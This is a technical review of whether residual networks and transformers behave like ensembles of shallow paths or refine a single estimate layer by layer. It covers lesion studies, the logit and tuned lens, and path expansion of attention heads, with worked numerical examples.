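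So a network can be trained without paths through more than 23 blocks. But the 23 active blocks still ran in sequence, each on the output of the one before, and no path of 11 blocks ran by itself. The procedure is close to stochastic depth, an existing method that leaves out random blocks during training. Stochastic depth improved resilience to deletion only slightly, though it might be expected to make blocks much less dependent on one another. The paper infers that ordinary training already leaves the network depending little on individual blocks.

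### Many paths without much depth

If a deep ResNet is really a large collection of short paths, a shallow network with as many paths should do about as well. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested this by putting k functions side by side in each block:

x_(l+1) = x_l + f¹(x_l) + f²(x_l) + … + fᵏ(x_l).

A path can include or omit each function, so n blocks with k functions each have 2^(kn) paths. The networks compared all have about 1.7 million parameters.

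| Network | Blocks × functions per block | Paths | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet of 2015, 110 layers | 54 × 1 | 2⁵⁴ | 6.61% |
| ResNet of 2016, 110 layers | 54 × 1 | 2⁵⁴ | 6.37% |
| Multi-residual, 14 layers | 6 × 10 | 2⁶⁰ | 6.42% |
| Multi-residual, 8 layers | 3 × 23 | 2⁶⁹ | 7.37% |

The 14-layer network almost matches the 110-layer one, which is good evidence that this task doesn't require extreme depth, but weaker evidence that residual networks behave like ensembles. The network with the most paths did worst, so the number of paths cannot be all that matters. In a smaller comparison, an 8-layer multi-residual network had an error of 9.28 per cent, against 7.75 for an ordinary 24-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters. Abdi and Nahavandi conclude that their method helps only above some minimum depth. Above that depth, a 30-layer network with four functions per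 block reached 5.89 per cent, slightly better than the 6.02 they got by training the 2016 110-layer design themselves. That 6.02 is also better than the published 6.37 in the table, so the 14-layer network may be further behind the 110-layer one than the table shows.

Abdi and Nahavandi's results may also have a simpler explanation, which is that width can replace some depth. Their models put several functions side by side, which is much like using one wide function, and they describe the models as "wider, rather than deeper".

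### Where the comparison with an ensemble fails

Veit and colleagues write that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". In a strict ensemble, each model has its own weights, learns separately and produces its own prediction. In a residual network, half of all paths pass through the layers of any given block, so paths share weights, and training adjusts them together to improve a single output.

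A deeper problem is that a path has no output of its own. The unraveled formula contains the term f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)), which can be split into one term per path, f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)), only if f₂ is linear.

Take f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = max(0, x − 1), with an input of 1. The second block receives 1 + 1 = 2, and f₂(2) = 1. Applied to each part separately, f₂ gives f₂(1) + f₂(1) = 0 + 0 = 0. The network's output is 2 + 1 = 3, but the four paths taken separately add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. The missing 1 belongs to no path. It exists only because the skipped input and the output of f₁ reach f₂ together and push it over its threshold. (Elhage and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by studying transformers without MLP layers.)

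One can still divide the output exactly, but the parts then belong to combinations of blocks. Run the example with every possible set of blocks deleted, and credit each combination with whatever its smaller combinations do not already explain:

| Blocks left in | Output | New contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ only | 2 | 1 |
| f₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 3, as they should. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out this calculation, known as Möbius inversion, on two trained ImageNet networks in *Do ResNets Route?* They ran all 256 combinations of ResNet-18's 8 blocks on 10,000 images, and all 65,536 combinations of ResNet-34's 16 blocks on 1,000 images.

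Yan and colleagues first tried adding up the outputs of all the partly deleted networks. For ResNet-18, this gave a vector about 79 times too long. Averaging the outputs removed most of the excess length, but the result had the same top class as the full network for only 0.6 per cent of images. For ResNet-34, no such method raised this agreement above 2.5 per cent. They conclude that the path view describes a network's structure but not what its branches contribute to a prediction.

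The conclusion is right, but this test does not establish it, because the outputs do not add up to the full network's output even when the network is linear. Suppose the input is 1 and f₁ and f₂ both return their input. Keeping or removing each block gives four networks, with outputs 1, 2, 2 and 4. These sum to 9 and average 2.25, while the full network outputs 4. The four paths contribute 1 each, so they do sum to 4. Summing the outputs counts some paths more than once, because the network with both blocks already contains all four.

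The Möbius contributions are more informative. If the blocks acted separately, all the contributions beyond the baseline would come from single blocks. Yan and colleagues squared the contributions and totalled them separately for each combination size. The totals peaked at combinations of 5 blocks in ResNet-18 and 10 in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, combinations of up to 3 blocks accounted for about 14 per cent of the overall sum.

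The positions of these peaks are poor evidence that particular groups of five or ten blocks work together. The contribution of k blocks is calculated by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ outputs, so large combinations tend to get large values whatever the network does. If the outputs were unrelated random numbers, the average size of a combination, weighted in the same way, would be two-thirds of the number of blocks, or 5.3 and 10.7. These are close to the measured averages of 5.0 and 9.9. The result does rule out blocks that contribute independently.

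A separate objection to the lesion tests is that their results have another possible explanation. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) presents the ensemble interpretation alongside that of Greff and colleagues, who hold that successive blocks refine one estimate. If each block makes only a small correction, deleting one should do little harm, whether or not the network behaves like an ensemble.

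### A formal version of the ensemble

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, gave the ensemble view a precise form. They multiply each block's contribution by a number λ, so that block i computes z + λF_i(z), and expand n blocks in powers of λ:

z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F_j′(z)F_i(z) + terms in λ³ and higher powers.

The first sum runs over single blocks F_i, each applied to the original input z. With λ = 1/n, this sum is a plain average of n one-block models, so "ensemble" is a fair name for it. The second sum runs over pairs of blocks in which i comes before j. For each pair, it contains the slope of F_j at z multiplied by F_i(z), rather than the composition F_j(F_i(z)) that the word "path" suggests.

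For instance, let F₁(x) = x and F₂(x) = x², with an input of 1. The first block gives 1 + λ, and the second gives 1 + λ + λ(1 + λ)², which multiplies out to 1 + 2λ + 2λ² + λ³. The theorem gives the correct λ² coefficient, which is the slope of x² at 1 times F₁(1), or 2 × 1 = 2. Using the composition F₂(F₁(1)) as the coefficient would give 1. The series up to λ² gives 1.22 at λ = 0.1, where the true value is 1.221, and 5 at λ = 1, where the true value is 6.

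Ordinary residual networks have λ = 1, where the higher terms can be large. Dherin and Munn note that the number of terms grows combinatorially with depth, and they attribute the instability of very deep networks without normalisation to this growth. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, an unnormalised network with λ = 1 trained at 10 layers but not at 100. With λ = 1/n, a 1,000-layer network trained to 81.5 per cent accuracy. With λ = 1/√n, accuracy at that depth rose to 86.8 per cent, compared with 88.3 per cent for an unscaled network with batch normalisation. The larger λ gives more weight to the higher terms, and Dherin and Munn suspect that 1/n shrinks those terms too much. If so, the networks benefit from the part of the series that least resembles an average of simple models.

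Yan and colleagues shrank λ in trained networks without retraining them. At λ = 0.8, ResNet-18 kept its original top prediction on 73 per cent of images, and at 0.5 on only 5 per cent. This shows that these networks rely on their blocks at full strength, but not that a network trained with a small λ would fail.

Dherin and Munn say their formula verifies the ensemble perspective, but they call the analogy "not exact" because the paths share weights. They mention three other formal treatments. The first uses boosting, a way of combining weak models into a strong one. The second treats a residual network as a step-by-step approximation to a differential equation, and also yields a series whose higher terms combine more blocks. The third, called jet expansions, breaks a network into paths to interpret it.

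### Lesion tests on language models

In transformers, researchers usually delete a block's attention and MLP layers together. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of this kind on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 blocks. Deleting the first block ruined the model, but deleting any other block barely raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The authors knew of no earlier test on transformers except one on vision transformers.

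In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single blocks and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, then tested the models on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy, except when the change involved the first block or, in Pythia, the last. Swapping two middle blocks did less harm than deleting one. They cite the 2016 work and hypothesise that language models, too, form ensembles of shallow sub-networks. The objection about small corrections also applies to this hypothesis.

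In the same year, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried a wider range of changes, mainly on the 32 blocks of Llama 2 7B. They altered a stretch of blocks in the middle, gradually lengthened it, and measured the effect on several benchmarks. Running the blocks in random order did less harm than running them in reverse, which did less harm than running them in parallel, which in turn did less harm than skipping them.

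The parallel version is the closest to a direct test of an ensemble. Every middle block received the same input, and the block after them received the average of their outputs. If the blocks worked independently, this arrangement would lose nothing. Most scores fell only gradually, but performance on a set of mathematical word problems collapsed. Feeding the average back through the same blocks several times recovered some of the loss, which suggests that the blocks use one another's output.

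Sun and colleagues also replaced the middle blocks with copies of the central one. This was the most harmful change they tested, much worse than skipping the blocks. So the middle blocks can work on one another's inputs, but they do different things.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much later blocks depend on earlier ones by skipping one block of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recording how much the contribution of every later block changed. Skipping a block in the first half of the model changed later contributions considerably, but skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though the late blocks were just as important for the prediction. The second half therefore behaves somewhat like a set of independent contributors, while blocks in the first half build on one another. The study used only 10 mathematical problems,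 but it recorded the largest change over all positions and problems, so the small values in the second half are fairly convincing.

Results from 2026 complicate the idea that most blocks are dispensable:

- *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that one can remove any one of 21 blocks in Llama 2 7B, out of 31 tested, for less than half a point of perplexity. The other ten cost more.
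- According to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), removing the earliest block can raise perplexity above 10,000. After that, the cost of a removal rises with depth, both in a pre-norm model and in the paper's own post-norm-style design. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a late block can matter greatly for the output and still have little effect on the few blocks after it.
- *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. Shuffling their layers reduced average accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them reduced it to 0.682. Tolerance of reordering is evidently not a general property of transformers.

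*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, bears on whether blocks fail independently. It evaluated about 53,000 pruned language models from four families, covering every subset of groups of blocks. Without repair, it was best to remove groups from separate places in the model. When a linear map replaced the missing blocks, it became best to remove one continuous stretch. Su and colleagues attribute the change to interactions among nearby blocks, which the linear map absorbs. Plausibly, neighbouring blocks partly stand in for each other, so removing several together does more damage than their separate removals would suggest, an effect that tests deleting one block at a time cannot detect.

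### Does depth help by averaging?

If neighbouring blocks do similar work, extra depth might help by averaging out their errors. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main benefit of depth in language models. Suppose that each of ℓ blocks supplies 1/ℓ of a required change, with an independent error of size e/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total is √ℓ × e/ℓ = e/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/ℓ.

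Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models. The depth term fell as 1/ℓ to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, which agrees with averaging. They then trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network's blocks had unrelated random weights, the exponent was about 1. When its blocks all had the same weights, so that the state followed a smooth curve, the exponent was close to 1 early in training and approached 3 by the end. An exponent near 1 could therefore come from averaging, or from a smooth process that the network has not finished learning.

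To decide between these, they looked at the updates. In Pythia 410M, most middle blocks turned the stream by similar small angles, and deeper Pythia models took smaller steps. The updates of neighbouring blocks were nearly perpendicular, which counts against a smooth curve. It also makes the word "similar" a little puzzling, because blocks that all supply the same correction should push partly in the same direction, and any shared part of these updates must be small compared with the rest.

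Other evidence makes it plausible that deeper models mostly do the same work in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the residual stream of one Qwen model to that of a deeper one. The maps worked best between blocks at the same relative depth, so the middle of the shallow model matched the middle of the deep one. If the deeper model had used its extra blocks for new kinds of computation, its last blocks should have had no good match in the shallow one.

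Liu and colleagues did not delete any blocks, and they concede that other mechanisms could produce the same exponent and the same pattern of updates. They also allow for a weaker version, in which groups of blocks have different functions and averaging happens within each group. For example, they traced how Pythia 12B completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, and found one group of blocks that retrieves facts about the building and a later group that extracts the city. The weaker version fits the lesion tests better, because it explains why Llama 2 still works without one of its middle blocks but fails when copies of one middle block replace the others. Each ensemble in this version consists of neighbouring blocks with similar functions, and has far fewer members than the 2ⁿ paths of the unraveled view.

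## Do successive layers refine a single estimate?

The rival explanation of the lesion tests, that each block makes only a small correction, comes from a 2016 theory by Greff and colleagues called unrolled iterative estimation. They proposed that each level of abstraction in a deep image network belongs to a whole stage, a run of blocks between two changes in the size of the representation. The usual view gave each layer its own level, with edges first, then shapes, then objects. In their theory, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of that level's features, and the later blocks improve it without changing what each feature stands for.

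### Estimates that are right on average

Let A be the value that a feature approaches within a stage, and a_k its value after block k. Both depend on the image. Greff and colleagues require that

E[a_k − A] = 0

for every block in the stage, where E is the average over all images. An early estimate may be far off for any one image, but it must not be too high or too low on average.

Subtracting the condition for block k − 1 from the condition for block k gives E[a_k − a_(k−1)] = 0. In a ResNet, a_k = a_(k−1) + F, so E[F] = 0, which means that a block's additions must average zero. The sum itself doesn't follow from the condition, since any layer's output equals its input plus some difference.

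To test the condition, they ran 5,000 validation images through a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the first three stages the mean error stayed close to zero, and its standard deviation shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low on average. They call this stage a probable weak link in the architecture, but it could equally be one that their theory doesn't describe.

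The positive results are also weaker than they look. Suppose that half of all images contain a cat and, independently, half are mainly red. After one block, a unit is +1 if the image contains a cat and −1 if it doesn't. After the next block, the last of the stage, the same unit is +1 if the image is mainly red and −1 if it isn't. If A is the stage's final output, the error after the first block averages zero with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the error after the last block is zero. The unit passes both tests even though it has switched from representing "cat" to representing "red". The spread tends to shrink in any running sum, because the error after block k is the total of what the later blocks add, and fewer blocks remain as k increases.

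Pictures of what individual units respond to are more direct evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce one example from Chu and colleagues, who followed a filter through the three blocks of a first stage. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated it most showed three light sources and six shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections. The filter became more selective but still responded to roughly the same thing.

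### Highway layers as weighted averages

In the estimation view, a highway layer uses its gate T to combine two estimates of the same feature, its input a and a newly computed value H. If both estimates are right on average, a weighted sum of them is too, provided that the weights add up to 1. Weighting the new estimate by T and the old one by 1 − T gives the highway formula, (1 − T)a + TH.

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the mixture is (1 − T)²σ_a² + T²σ_H². It is smallest when

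T = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_H²).

If the old estimate has a variance of 1 and the new one has a variance of 3, the best gate value is 0.25, and the mixture's variance is 0.75, lower than either. Greff and colleagues also derive the general case, in which the errors are correlated. Under their result, the negative gate bias with which highway networks start training amounts to an initial assumption that new estimates are noisy and should count for little. But the derivation only shows what an ideal gate would do, and training adjusts real gates to lower the loss, not to match this ideal.

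Greff and colleagues then compared highway networks with ResNets. Kaiming He and colleagues had reported that gates on the shortcut made image networks worse. Greff and colleagues argued that those gates were too simple, because each gate used only one point of the image at a time. With gates as expressive as the layers they controlled, a 50-layer highway network had a top-5 error on ImageNet of 7.29 per cent, compared with 7.17 per cent for a ResNet with about as many parameters.

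For language, the gates mattered much more. They took a recurrent language model that builds its word vectors from characters, and changed only the few layers that process those vectors:

| Layer | Formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | H(x) | 92.60 |
| Residual | H(x) + x | 91.32 |
| Gate on the new value only | H(x) · T(x) + x | 82.94 |
| Gate on the old value only | H(x) + x · C(x) | 79.15 |
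| Highway | H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)) | 79.13 |

The best versions all have a gate that can shrink the old value. Greff and colleagues conclude that this task requires replacing some features while keeping others. A purely additive layer can remove an old value only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues later suspected that transformers do this, and called it "memory management". The experiment therefore counts against the idea that small additions to a fixed set of features are always enough.

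### Does refinement compete with the ensemble view?

Greff and colleagues object that the ensemble view does not explain how a layer can work in so many sub-networks when its input is different in each. If every layer built new features from the previous layer's features, the next layer could not use its input after one was removed. In their view, the next layer still receives the same features, only estimated less accurately. The same reasoning applies to reordering blocks within a stage, since they all take in and produce the same kind of representation.

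The refinement view answers a question that the unraveled view doesn't address, so the two are partly compatible. The unraveled view's list of paths is correct for any weights, including those of a network that refines an estimate. The views conflict over whether blocks need one another's output. Members of an ordinary ensemble don't, but a block that corrects an estimate does, because it has to respond to the error that remains. Suppose the estimate is 1 too low and two blocks can each add the missing 1. If the blocks run in sequence, the second has nothing left to correct, but if they run in parallel, both add 1 and the result is 1 too high.

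Sun and colleagues' parallel test on Llama 2 favours refinement here, because repeated passes through the same blocks recovered some of the lost performance.

### Steps down the loss gradient

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, replaced the unknown target A with something measurable, the network's loss. Let L(h) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to a state h. If a block adds a small vector F, the change in loss is roughly the dot product of F with the gradient of L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Applying this to every block from i onwards gives

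L(h_L) = L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂L(h_j)/∂h_j + terms in F² and higher powers.

The approximation is accurate only for small steps. For example, suppose the state is a single number h = 0 and the loss is (h − 1)², so the gradient is −2. For a block that adds 0.1, the approximation gives a change in loss of −0.2, close to the true change of −0.19. For a block that adds 1.5, it gives −3, but the true change is only −0.75.

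Training lowers the loss on the left, so it favours blocks whose output points against the gradient, but only the sum has to be negative. One block could raise the provisional loss while producing something that a later block uses to lower it by more. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether each block lowers the loss by itself.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient in four kinds of ResNet. A cosine of −1 would mean a step straight down the gradient, and a cosine of 0 would mean a step at right angles to it. The cosines were consistently negative, especially in the later blocks, but the last block of a 110-layer network had a cosine of only about −0.1.

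Early blocks sometimes behaved differently. In a network of ten blocks that all had the same size, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as the state it received, and deleting it severely damaged the network's performance. Most later blocks made small changes and could be deleted with little harm. The standard 110-layer network had no block this extreme, and Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the extra layers between its stages change the representation instead. This agrees with Greff's division into stages. So whether early blocks build features and late ones refine them, as is commonly said, depends on the architecture.

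They also tested whether repeating the last block would refine the estimate further, as it should if the block carries out a step of refinement. They applied it 20 more times, scaling down its output to stop the state from growing out of control. Accuracy on the roughly 51 test images near the border between two classes rose from 43 to 53 per cent, a gain of about five images, but the loss over the whole test set went up.

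Sharing weights is a stricter test, because blocks that all do the same job should be able to use the same weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues made all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage share one set of weights. Training went badly until they let each block keep its own normalisation. The shared 110-layer network then had an error of 6.62 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.99 per cent for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13 per cent for an unshared 110-layer network. So the repeated steps helped, and the blocks were similar but not interchangeable.

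Nora Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 per cent of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, though this is far more than random vectors of such high dimension would produce. The square of a cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector, so even a cosine of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the update's squared length. Each layer reliably moves the prediction slightly in the right direction, but nearly all of its update lies in other directions and could include messages to other layers.

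### Decoding the stream halfway through

The logit lens is a more vivid way to look for an improving estimate in language models. (A logit is a token's score.) In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) used it to decode the intermediate states of GPT-2. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the early states often decoded to nonsense or to shallow guesses with the right part of speech. Later guesses moved towards the final prediction and often came close to it well before the last layer. After "an aut", for example, the model first favoured "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive".

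The toy transformer from the start of this report shows the same kind of trajectory. Decoding its stream with the lens gives the two words scores of 0 and 2 after the embedding, 1.5 and 2 after the attention layer, and 3 and 2 after the MLP layer. The second word scores higher until the last layer puts the first word ahead, as if correcting a guess.

nostalgebraist gives two reasons why the trick works. A skip connection tends to keep the meaning of directions the same from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Making a change of 1 in a single step costs 1² = 1, while making it in four steps of 0.25 costs 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Small steps in a common set of directions could therefore arise for reasons that have nothing to do with estimation.

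One of the post's examples does not fit the refinement view well. The text used the word "plasma", then repeated the phrase that had led up to it. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the lens showed this prediction only in the last few layers. Information about the word must have been available all along in a form that did not look like a prediction. In an addendum, nostalgebraist found that the stream at the first occurrence of "plasma" preserved the word unusually well, perhaps so that later positions could copy it. nostalgebraist also warns in the post that the lens shows only some of the information in the stream.

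The logit lens also fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues report that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens consistently favoured certain tokens, and its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the corresponding gap between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

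Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the state h through a learned linear map and shift, Ah + b, with a separate A and b for each layer. Training adjusts A and b to match the decoded prediction to the model's final one as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. The predictions were less biased, had much lower perplexity, and improved fairly smoothly with depth.

The need for such a map weakens the original form of the theory, in which Greff and colleagues proposed that each unit estimates the same feature throughout a stage. In transformers, the way the stream encodes information changes with depth, although a map fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers. This change is consistent with layers improving a prediction, but not with units representing fixed features. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so its success at an early layer shows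 that the state contains useful evidence about that output, not that the model has already made the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues decomposed the stream instead of decoding it, because they expected a stream that holds many messages in superposition to be unusually hard to interpret as a whole.

The two methods can lead to different conclusions about what a component does. If the first word's output weights in the toy model were (2, 0, 0) instead of (2, 0, 1), the head's output would have no direct effect on either score, so the logit lens would show no change after the attention layer. But the neuron would still fire only because of what the head wrote.

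### How language models use their depth

Csordás and colleagues looked for a change of role between early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle, and the direction of the contributions changed at the same point. For much of the first half, they pointed partly against the existing stream (a negative cosine), which suggests that the layers were erasing some of its content. In the second half they pointed partly along it (a positive cosine), which suggests strengthening what was already there. The researchers caution that superposition makes these cosines hard to interpret, and that a new feature written at right angles to the stream would not show up in them.

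Their intervention on future tokens is more informative. They skipped a layer for only the first part of a text, then measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the computation on those tokens considerably. Skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. So late layers mostly improve the prediction for their own token, while early layers also produce information that other tokens use. The logit lens suddenly began to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth, but this is weaker evidence than the intervention because the lens can fail on early layers.

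Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems in a mathematics benchmark or for questions that require more steps of reasoning, though they tested only 20 examples for each level. A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), compared models of different sizes and training methods on tasks from ordinary language understanding to competition mathematics. It likewise concludes that models do not fully use their later layers to build new features.

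Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that easier predictions need fewer layers. They applied the tuned lens to four models and found that function words such as "the" reached the top of the ranking earlier than nouns and verbs. In answers of several tokens, the first token needed the most layers. These findings are compatible with Csordás's because the two studies measure different things, and a prediction can settle early while the same layers go on influencing one another.

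Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. The model later replaced around 80 per cent of those early guesses, so "refine" understates the change. The early guesses may also come from the lens rather than the model, because a lens trained to match the final output will predict common tokens when the state contains little useful information. Gupta and colleagues report checks on the lens intended to address this.

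They also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the lens. While Pythia answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its state at the answer position with one from a task of labelling text as positive or negative. The model still answered with A, B, C or D after a replacement in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one in the later layers. The early result is hard to explain by refinement at a single position, since the replacement had removed the estimate there. Presumably, attention heads copied the question's format again from the other tokens.

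Skip connections also don't inevitably produce late refinement. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Both kinds depended more on their later layers than ordinary models do. Fully looped models, which come closest to literal iteration, were less robust when the researchers interfered with their layers, so tolerance of deletions is a poor test for iteration.

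### One estimate or many messages?

Taken strictly, refinement and communication are different accounts of what a layer writes. If layers refine one estimate, each improves the same content, and any later layer can take over from any earlier one. If the stream is a channel, a layer may write something that only one later head reads, that never looks like a prediction, and that another layer then erases. The accounts lead to different expectations:

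| Experiment | If layers refine one estimate | If layers send separate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Decode what a layer wrote as a prediction | The prediction improves | Some of it has no visible effect |
| Hide one layer's output from later layers, one at a time | Similar, modest effects on all of them | Large effects on a few |
| Make several layers share weights | Little harm | Loss of particular functions |
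| Delete one component | Later layers reduce the remaining error | Its readers fail unless another component sends the same message |

Csordás and colleagues ran a version of the second experiment. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn, without letting the change spread further. Strong effects were concentrated in a few pairs of layers, which were not always close together. This supports communication, but it shows only which layers are involved, not which directions they use. *From Growing to Looping* describes another pattern, in which every fourth layer depends directly on most of the layers before it. Neither account predicts this in its simplest form.

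The fourth experiment often produces self-repair, in which later components make up for a deleted one. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, lists self-repair as support for iterative inference, but calls iterative inference and specialised circuits "non-competing" hypotheses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) suggests how both could be true. An early component writes a signal that some task, such as copying a name, needs doing. Several later heads can do it. The first to read the signal performs the task and probably writes another signal that it is done. If that head is missing, the next one takes over. This would look like error correction from outside, but the components would be coordinating through signals. The proposal is only a sketch, and self-repair alone cannot confirm it.

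The two accounts can therefore describe the same network, but how much of the stream each one covers is still unknown. Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affect the tuned lens, replaced the stream's values along them with averages, and saw that these directions tended to matter for the model's own output as well. A more decisive test would do the reverse, replacing everything except those directions with averages and measuring the effect on later layers and later tokens. If layers only refine a prediction, the effect should be small.

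## How does path expansion take a transformer apart?

Elhage and colleagues worked on the model's weights instead of decoding the stream. Their method, path expansion, rewrites an attention-only transformer (one without MLP layers) as a sum of terms, each running from the input tokens to the output scores. The sum is exact if the attention patterns are held fixed, and researchers can inspect each term's weights. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had published almost the same sum nine months earlier in *Attention is not all you need* (2021), for a different purpose.

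### One layer, multiplied out

A transformer with no layers at all only looks up the current token's vector in the embedding matrix W_E and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U:

T = W_U W_E.

This product is a table with one score for every pair of current and next tokens. The model can't use earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, that is, how often one token follows another.

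A head does two things to the stream. It averages the vectors at different positions, using its attention pattern A as the weights, and it multiplies the result by its OV matrix, W_OV. Write A ⊗ W_OV for the two operations together, and 1 for the skip connection. A one-layer model is then a product with one factor per step, to be read from right to left:

T = W_U · (1 + Σ A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · W_E,

where the sum runs over the heads h. Multiplying out the bracket gives

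**T = W_U W_E + Σ A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).**

The first term is the direct path, where the token's own vector travels along the stream to the output without passing through any head. Each head adds one more term, so a layer of 12 heads gives 13 terms.

The toy transformer used earlier, with its MLP layer removed, shows how the terms add up. The direct path takes the second token's embedding, (0, 1, 0), and gives the two words scores of 0 and 2. According to the entries of W_U W_OV W_E, the head would add 2 to the first word's score and nothing to the second's if it attended fully to the first token. Attending to the second token would add nothing to either score. The head puts a weight of 0.75 on the first token, so it adds 1.5 to the first word's score and 0 to the second's. The total scores are 1.5 and 2, the same as the logit lens gave after the attention layer.

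Elhage and colleagues call W_U W_OV W_E the head's OV circuit. It is a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. A second table, the QK circuit W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, shows how strongly each token attends to every other token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but contains much less information than that. Everything a head moves must pass through its 64 dimensions, so two matrices of 3.2 million numbers each are enough to reconstruct the OV circuit.

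### Freezing the attention patterns

The formula is not linear in the tokens, because A depends on them through a softmax. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining that the model runs twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern. The second run reuses those patterns, so only matrix multiplication remains and the scores (or logits) are a linear function of the tokens.

Suppose someone replaces the first token in the toy model with one whose embedding is (4, 0, 0). With the pattern frozen, the head still attends to it with a weight of 0.75, and its contribution to the first word's score doubles from 1.5 to 3. In an ordinary run, the new token would also have a new key, so the weight might rise to 0.9 and the contribution to 3.6. The frozen model therefore shows what a head moves given where it attends, but one has to study the QK circuit to find out why it attends there.

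In a one-layer model, all the heads read the same embeddings, so no head's attention pattern depends on another head. Ignoring normalisation, deleting a head therefore removes only its own term from the scores. In a two-layer model, deleting a first-layer head can also change where the second-layer heads attend.

### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

Each head term involves the token the head attends to, the current token, and the next token, whose score the head changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because other tokens can lie between the first and the second. One of their examples is "Israel", then later "K", then "nes", where the last two begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Another comes from how models split words. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, so some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise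 the score of "alph".

Most heads in the one-layer model from "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" turned out to copy. The paper measured this using the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores when a head attends to it. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but by this measure 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying. The measure isn't conclusive, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own scores, but the largest entries also suggested that most heads copy.

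The expansion also explains why a head can raise the score of a wrong next token. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV circuit depends only on the token the head attends to, "keep", so it must raise "mind" and "bay" together. If full attention to "keep" adds 2 to both scores, and "in" and "at" each attend to it with a weight of 0.5, then the head adds 1 to both scores after either word, which also promotes the nonsensical "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors, though they did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions.

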